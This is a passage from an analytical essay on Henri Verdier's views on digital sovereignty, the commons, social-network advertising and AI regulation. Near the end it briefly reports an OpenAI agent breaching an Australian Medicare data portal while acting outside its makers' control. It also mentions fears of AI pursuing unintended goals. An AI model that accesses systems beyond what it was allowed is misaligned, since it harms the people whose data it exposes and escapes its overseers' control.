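Verdier's clearest example of dependence is Google Maps. Many public websites and start-ups displayed its maps through an interface that Google controlled. In 2018 Google changed its prices, multiplying them by 100 for some users. Verdier, who was then running DINSIC, saw sub-prefectures (the State's local offices) close websites because they could not afford 3,000 euros a year.

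OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map that Verdier had worked with at Etalab, removes this risk because its licence lets anyone copy the whole database and publish maps from it. No supplier can take the data away, and if a company that serves the maps raises its prices, a website can switch to another or its owner can run a server. Verdier told the deputies in 2020 that working with free data is the best guarantee that it will remain accessible. In 2026 he argued that the commons do not give France control of the whole system, but they prevent any single company from taking it over.

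The example also shows that a commons still needs someone to run the server, and an office that can't afford 3,000 euros for Google probably has no technician to do it. The sub-prefectures would have needed a shared map service from the State or another supplier. Here, Verdier's argument for the commons depends on his argument for public developers.

Open standards can work in a similar way. Verdier told the inquiry about rickshaw drivers in Bangalore who did not want to give Uber 40% of their income. Their union had its own booking application built for about 5,000 euros, using an open standard that already described journeys, identities and payments. He gave no figures on how many passengers use the application, and it is of little value to drivers if passengers don't book through it.

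The strongest objection to relying on the commons is that the digital giants can use their money to take them over. Benjamin Pajot described this in a 2020 foreign ministry paper that called digital commons levers of sovereignty. The English version, *Barbed wire on the Internet prairie*, lists Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, where programmers share code, for 7.5 billion dollars and IBM's purchase of the open-source company Red Hat for 34 billion. Pajot argues that large companies finance open components, gain influence over standards and recruitment, and then sell the components in closed products. He proposes a support fund and a European foundation that could check that companies respect the licences.

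Verdier made the same point about Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. He said in 2026 that Google had given Mozilla so many developers and so much money that it became completely dependent on Google. He concluded that a free licence protects a program only if the program has an active community and steady funding. As ambassador, he had backed a European consortium for digital commons. The consortium took three years to negotiate with Brussels and will have a few million euros, whereas French ministries spend 2 billion a year on licences.

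An essay in La Vie des idées (2024) blames the State as well. It describes how the State replaced its own expertise with contracts, choosing from an extremely limited set of suppliers, and how this steadily reduced the room for digital sovereignty. This is a problem for Verdier's programme, because the State cannot maintain a commons without the expertise it has given up. His own testimony about departments with two developers supports the criticism.

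### Advertising and public debate

In 2022 Verdier published *Le business de la haine* ("The business of hate") with Jean-Louis Missika, a media sociologist and former deputy mayor of Paris. Missika and Verdier (2022) argue that social networks have changed the nature of public debate within twenty years, and they trace the harm to advertising.

The argument starts with how social networks earn money, which is by selling their users' attention to advertisers rather than charging them. They earn more if people stay longer and if they can predict what each person will respond to, so they record users' behaviour and use algorithms to choose the posts and advertisements each person sees. According to the book's publisher, these algorithms shut people in sealed-off worlds. Two neighbours following the same election may then see such different news that they have little in common to argue about.

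In the interview with CEPA, two weeks before the book came out, Verdier distinguished the internet, which he described as neutral and decentralised, from social networks, which he described as companies that select and promote content. Outsiders cannot freely add services to these networks or examine their algorithms. Regulating Facebook therefore did not mean controlling the internet, which France was suspected in Europe of wanting to do.

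He connected the business model to politics through targeted campaigning. In 2020 he told the deputies that some American candidates spent up to half a billion dollars to use a database with 50 facts about each of 200 million Americans, and sent 3,000 to 4,000 different messages to different profiles. In the CEPA interview he said the database had 200 facts per voter. These figures are best read as illustrations.

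This is also the weakest part of his argument. He told the deputies that sociologists linked such fragmentation to rising violence, but he named no study. He also pointed out that Europe restricts political advertising, caps campaign spending and protects privacy. Since the same networks operate on both continents, his own account implies that election law may matter as much as the algorithms.

In the CEPA interview, the remedy Verdier drew from the book was an American precedent, the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to present contrasting views on important public questions. He admired the reasoning that citizens' right to varied information outweighed a company's right to say whatever it wanted. The Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, adopted the doctrine in 1949, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1969. Verdier got this history wrong, saying the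 Court had adopted it in 1943 and citing a further ruling from 1963. The precedent shows that the United States has regulated the media for democratic reasons, but the legal argument does not transfer easily to social networks, because the Court relied on a shortage of broadcasting frequencies, which they do not face.

As ambassador, he worked on narrower measures. After a gunman attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook spent hours debating what counted as terrorism. Over the following week, people tried to repost material from the attack a million times on Facebook and 400,000 times on YouTube. France and New Zealand launched the Christchurch Call, under which States report terrorist content, companies remove it within an hour, and civil-society groups check that States respect the right to a defence. Verdier called the results positive. He also wanted companies to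 share data so that outsiders could check their claims about moderation, because he thought an annual report was no longer enough.

None of these measures changes how the networks make money. Verdier had said in 2020 that fighting hate speech meant questioning the attention economy and personalised advertising, and that no State could do this alone. He praised the Digital Services Act for letting companies choose their own methods and making them answer for them, without making the State or Europe the judge of truth. That is a good reply to northern Europeans who feared censorship, but the Act leaves the advertising model largely in place.

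At the 2020 hearing, the deputy Laure de La Raudière questioned Verdier's commitment to a single worldwide internet. She said China already had its own, and a European one would let Europe apply its laws clearly. Verdier replied that fragmentation would cost growth, limit free expression and make it harder for peoples to understand one another. He accepted that laws and applications would differ between regions, but wanted to preserve the shared technical core. By 2026 he was presenting sovereignty as a condition of democracy, which he said becomes "an empty shell" if the people cannot decide to protect their data or keep pornography from their children.

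### France's own share of the blame

Much of Verdier's testimony concerns what American companies and governments do. Tariq Krim, an internet entrepreneur, places more of the responsibility on France. In *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée* ("Digital sovereignty, a missed opportunity"), Krim (2023) attributes the country's dependence to the decline of its telecoms industry, the State's loss of its own computing capacity, and a model of growth based on using the large American platforms. He names no official when summarising his case, so he isn't answering Verdier directly, but his second cause concerns the State computing that Verdier coordinated for three years.

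Verdier agrees with much of this. In 2026 he described a "series of failures", from the half-failed national computing plan, the *plan Calcul*, to the lost battle over operating systems. He recalled that France Télécom had dropped its internet research in favour of Minitel, its own pre-web terminal network, although Inria had invented some of the internet's founding technologies. He thought France had lost twenty years, partly because Silicon Valley innovates differently, launching many projects and quickly abandoning most of them, and partly because of American military money.

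Krim's point about growth is harder for Verdier to answer. In 2022 Verdier told CEPA with some pride that France had gone from three unicorns, private companies worth a billion dollars, to 25 under President Macron. Yet he had told the deputies in 2020 that most French start-ups make smartphone applications, under terms set by half a dozen companies. If he was right, some of that growth may have deepened the dependence he was trying to reduce.

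Official opinion has since moved closer to the views of both men. In October 2025 the Cour des comptes, the State's auditor, published a report on the sovereignty of the State's civil computer systems. The rapporteur quoted the report's finding that France was struggling to meet its stated ambition at a later hearing of the same inquiry, according to the Assemblée nationale's record.

In 2026, the French council on AI and digital affairs, CIANum, called in *Souveraineté numérique* for urgent cooperation between public bodies, private companies and the digital commons. The trade site ActuIA's *Digital sovereignty* reports that the council no longer wants to treat sovereignty as a matter of national preference or as a choice between public and private solutions. The council proposes a "Digital Commons Factory" and a stronger role for a planned authority called Ariane.

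This is close to Verdier's view that France should use several levers at once, and it gives the commons a larger place than they usually had when he was ambassador. The council's choice of authors may have helped. They include Sébastien Soriano, who heads the mapping institute IGN; Aymeril Hoang, who runs EuroCommons; and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. Verdier had told the deputies that Poupard once advised the head of a large French company not to keep its data with Amazon because of the risk of espionage, and that the man replied that Poupard had no proof.

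## Writings and conversations on artificial intelligence

Verdier's known writings and conversations on artificial intelligence appeared outside his blog: two opinion articles, an interview and a long conversation. He was ambassador when he wrote the first article in 2020 and gave the interview in 2024. He had left government before the second article and the conversation came out in June 2026.

### A European model in 2020

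In *The politics of regulation in the age of AI*, Verdier (2020) called the need for regulation "obvious and urgent". The article appeared on 5 March 2020 on AI-Regulation.com, the website of a research chair in AI law. The European Commission had released a data strategy and a white paper on AI the month before, and Verdier spent much of the article aligning French priorities with them.

Verdier treated AI as a matter of national independence because large companies were competing to buy the best AI start-ups, many of them still at an early stage of research and funding. Companies in every sector, from retail to agriculture, wanted to add machine learning to their products, but few people knew how to build it. If foreign companies buy its start-ups, a country can train good researchers and still end up paying to use their work. Verdier wanted Europe to develop its own applications, technologies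 and infrastructure.

That would take data, so he called for sovereign cloud services and a common European market in which organisations could exchange data more easily. He thought Europe should make more use of industrial data, such as readings from factory machines, which contain no personal information. He also cited the Commission's plan to raise public and private investment to at least 20 billion euros a year. He wanted help for small companies that might find the new rules a burden.

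He hoped Europe would promote its model of regulation worldwide. He took the model's principles, including human oversight, security, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination, from a group of experts appointed by the Commission. He particularly stressed human responsibility for any damage an AI system causes. His example was the French data-protection law of 1978, under which a court may not base a decision solely on automated processing. A judge could consult a program's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, but would still have to reach the decision herself.

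The article lists Verdier's priorities as a diplomat but gives little idea of the law he would have written. He did not say which uses of AI Europe should forbid or who would inspect the systems.

### Monopoly as the greatest risk

By May 2024 ChatGPT had made AI a mass-market product, and governments were discussing whether it might one day escape human control. In the Polytechnique Insights interview *Are we moving towards global regulation of AI?* (2024), Verdier said he did not see an autonomous AI destroying humanity as a real possibility, "at least not with the models that are being developed right now".

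He considered monopoly the greatest risk, with the economy, society and the media coming to depend on a few companies that nobody could regulate. He saw this as a question of democracy. He said that good open-source models already existed and that the real battle was over whether governments would spend enough public money on training them for everyone's benefit.

Some public money followed in February 2025, when President Macron launched Current AI, a public-interest foundation, at the Paris summit. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, the foundation's backers include France, Germany, India and Kenya, and it aims to widen access to good datasets and invest in open-source tools. Such datasets and tools help people who build on open models, but training a leading model costs much more. Google is one of the foundation's core partners, which is awkward if the purpose is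 to depend less on a few companies.

Verdier also worried about surveillance. He observed that the AI that detects cancer could also help keep part of a population out of airports. In the past only powerful countries and their armies could do the most terrible things, but now the technology was on general sale. He thought AI could also undermine privacy law, which works by protecting personal data. A predictive model given someone's age, address and workplace can estimate their risk of cancer, even if they have never disclosed anything about their health.

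Even so, he thought governments could regulate AI with the GDPR, the existing rules on media responsibility and two or three other texts. He did not mention the AI Act, a law written specifically to regulate AI, which EU governments gave final approval a week later. His confidence in the GDPR is hard to reconcile with his point about prediction, because asking for people's consent to share data protects them less if a model can infer what they have chosen not to disclose.

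Verdier preferred to act internationally, because a company can set up in one country and serve another. He compared banning some kind of AI alone to unilateral disarmament, since the country would fear falling behind the others. He thought most developed countries regretted having left social networks alone until the companies were worth a trillion dollars. Governments were starting to agree on a few principles, such as letting experts audit the models, and he expected treaties to follow.

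### Remedy and poison

His longest discussion of AI is *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), a conversation that the online review La Grande Conversation published on 2 June 2026. Anne Alombert is a philosopher and a former member of the Conseil national du numérique, a body that advised the government on digital policy. Verdier and Philippe Lemoine, an entrepreneur and essayist, question her about her book *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On artificial stupidity"), so she does most of the talking and Verdier gives his own views in short remarks.

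Lemoine brings up the *pharmakon*, a Greek word for a substance that can be a remedy or a poison. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates asks what writing does to memory, since people who can look things up may stop remembering them. Lemoine thinks the effect depends on the dose, and asks Alombert why she treats AI as a poison from the start.

She replies that algorithms can be both, but that they become a poison when private companies use them purely for profit. She contrasts two tools that rely on AI. One is a chatbot that gives stock answers without sources. The other, which she helped to develop, searches the speech in online videos and takes a researcher to the moment when someone uses a given word. She concludes that society has to change what the technology is designed to do and how it makes money, because better habits among users will not be enough.

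Verdier comes closest to the idea of the *pharmakon*, a word he does not use, when the conversation turns to education. He says that everyone fears pupils will cheat with AI, but that French students very often load a course into a model and have it coach them for an exam. His hope thus rests on how students use existing tools, which Alombert had just argued was not enough. She still agrees with him, and suggests that teachers grade original and collective work, which she believes AI cannot automate.

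They also agree that people should learn the older skill first. Alombert wants children to multiply on paper before they use a calculator. Verdier adds that French naval officers begin their training on a sailing ship, because people who want to stay in charge of a technology need to know its history.

Alombert worries about dependence more than Verdier does. She cites a preprint by MIT researchers, who found that people who were used to writing with ChatGPT had more difficulty writing without it. She concedes the study may not be representative.

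### Chatbots, language and trust

Verdier points out that chatbots simulate emotion as well as thought. They tell users how right they are and apologise for mistakes, which makes it very hard to think about AI without imagining that it wants something. He says the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci would make robots talk like robots and ban AI that imitates feelings. Alombert agrees, and would also stop chatbots from saying "I". She argues that companies exploit people's tendency to see a person in a machine, and that a notice that the chatbot isn't human comes too late to prevent it.

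She fears that people will confide in a companion that demands no patience or effort, and will lose the skills they need to deal with one another. Verdier is less gloomy. He overheard his 20-year-old daughter call a man a real bastard for writing his break-up letter with ChatGPT, and he wonders whether young people will invent a new ethics. One overheard remark is weak evidence for that, and such disapproval would do little for someone who confides only in a chatbot.

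They disagree more openly about language. Lemoine asks how predicting the next word differs from forecasting a storm. Alombert answers that a forecast does not produce the storm, whereas a suggested word changes what people write and pushes everyone towards the most probable phrase. She adds that each person has a different way of speaking and of keeping silent. Verdier, citing the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, objects that the manner of speaking doesn't matter because people hear only the words and do not really listen. Alombert partly agrees but says that listeners still notice rhythm, accent, slips of the tongue and silences.

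Verdier has doubts about building a society on language technology, because he thinks language describes reality rather badly. He says that researchers in Silicon Valley worry that they have built models with no concept of reality. A model can answer a question about quantum mechanics, but when someone asks where her keys are, it has no concept of a space or of a person who owns keys.

This was a fair description of early chatbots, which learned only from text, but it is too sweeping for AI in late 2026. Current models can also interpret images and operate other software. Waymo's driverless cars, which must constantly track where they are, give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). A chatbot still cannot find keys it has no picture of, but a person helping by telephone would have the same limitation.

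Verdier adds that talk of an AI starting a nuclear war always begins from this missing grasp of reality. Some of it does, but many researchers who fear a loss of control worry instead that a system will understand the world well and use that understanding to pursue a goal its makers never intended. Models with a better grasp of reality would remove the problem Verdier describes but increase this second risk.

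He also predicts that within two or three years nobody will be able to prove anything in court with a video or a recording, because someone will always say that it is obviously fake. That probably goes too far, since courts have long dealt with forged documents and can ask who made a recording and who has kept it since. Alombert argues that, beyond the courts, general doubt is worse than being fooled by a fake, because people who assume that anything may be fake stop believing true reports as well.

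### Small models and other people's data

All three hope for smaller models, but for different reasons. Alombert wants specialised models that run locally on controlled data, for tasks that people have collectively decided to automate. Lemoine notes that a model with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) can run on a personal computer, and he believes that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, wants to put AI on every PC.

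Verdier says he shares Lemoine's hope but reads the situation "a little differently". Apart from Tesla, he says, the core of Silicon Valley is behavioural advertising. A few companies have a near-monopoly on it, but advertising is only 1% of the world economy. He argues that factories, farmers, lawyers and teachers don't need huge models that know everything about everyone. They need data that the advertising companies don't have. He therefore expects very small models with local uses, and says they will consume infinitely less energy.

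His description fits Google and Meta better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn most of their money from subscriptions and from charging businesses for use. Large general models have also spread well beyond advertising. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). A farm that needs to recognise one crop disease may do very well with a small model, but Verdier gives no example of a profession that has chosen one over the large models. inno3's *Session 3 communautés de commons AI*, a summary of talks on AI and the commons, confirms that small language models use less energy, but adds that they still cost enough to make sharing resources essential.

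The conversation also covers distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a large one. Lemoine explains that the White House considers it illicit and suspects Chinese companies of it, while China replies that American companies use small models distilled from Chinese open-source ones. Verdier is amused by the American complaint and calls it a thief robbing a thief, because the large models were built by copying the whole web without respecting any licence. He exaggerates slightly, since OpenAI signed a licensing agreement with Le Monde in 2024, but such agreements cover only a small part of the models' training data.

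He then asks whether the world needs a "law of humanity" to deal with companies built on mastering, and perhaps capturing, all human knowledge, but he doesn't say what such a law would contain. Alombert replies with a more practical suggestion that AI companies could contribute to a democratically managed fund for new works and collaborative platforms, since paying every author separately would be complicated.

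Lemoine sees some promise in Anthropic, which has hired social scientists and refused certain military uses of its models. Verdier concedes that the company sometimes shows signs of "greater ethics", but mistakenly describes its "constitutional AI" as an attempt to align models with the Constitution of the United States. The constitution is a set of principles that Anthropic itself compiled to train its models. The correction strengthens Alombert's objection that society has to agree on values before anyone aligns a machine with them. She would also like companies to study the side effects of chatbots before releasing them, as drug makers must with their products.

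### Who decides about AI

Later that month Verdier made a more political argument in *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI*, an opinion article published by the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil-society groups that France chaired in 2016. The G7 had met at Evian the week before. According to the G7 Research Group, the heads of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a working session there for the first time. Verdier wanted the people affected by AI to take part as well.

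Verdier writes that a handful of companies, investors and researchers are driving the AI revolution, and that governments have agreed on principles but done "almost nothing to alter Silicon Valley's trajectory". He includes Europe's laws in this criticism because he thinks they miss the essential point, that the public should decide what future it wants. He gets the date of the AI Act slightly wrong. It entered into force in August 2024, and its first obligations applied from 2025.

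He also criticises discussions of "AI safety" for dwelling on unknown existential risks while present harms go unaddressed. The two have become harder to separate. In June 2026, the month of his article, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The direct effects were minor, but this was a present harm caused by a system acting outside its makers' control.

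In these four texts, Verdier does not discuss whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, or what might happen if AI systems took over AI research. The texts are short and mostly about other things, so they don't indicate what he thinks about either.

The harms he does describe come mainly from public administrations. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated demands for money that many did not owe. In Britain, an algorithm set A-level grades when exams were cancelled during the pandemic, and in the Netherlands, a fraud-detection system led to false accusations. He blames the lack of safeguards, independent oversight and effective recourse. Robodebt simply averaged people's incomes, which required no AI in the modern sense. The case supports his older view that an official should be able to overrule the computer.

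His remedy is open deliberation among governments, companies, researchers and civil society. He cites a code of ethics for AI that officials and citizens' groups are writing together in the Dominican Republic, a bill that civil society and academics are drafting in Colombia, and Nigeria's commitment to an inclusive framework for digital governance. He reports no results from any of them, and none would give citizens a say over what the large laboratories train. Despite the article's title, he doesn't propose that the public own any models or computers. His 2024 call for publicly funded open models came closer.

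He is more persuasive about timing. He expects the next two years to be decisive because governments are now buying AI systems and writing the rules for buying them. Once they have committed to a supplier, changing course becomes far more expensive. He had the same worry in 2015 about the State's cloud contract.
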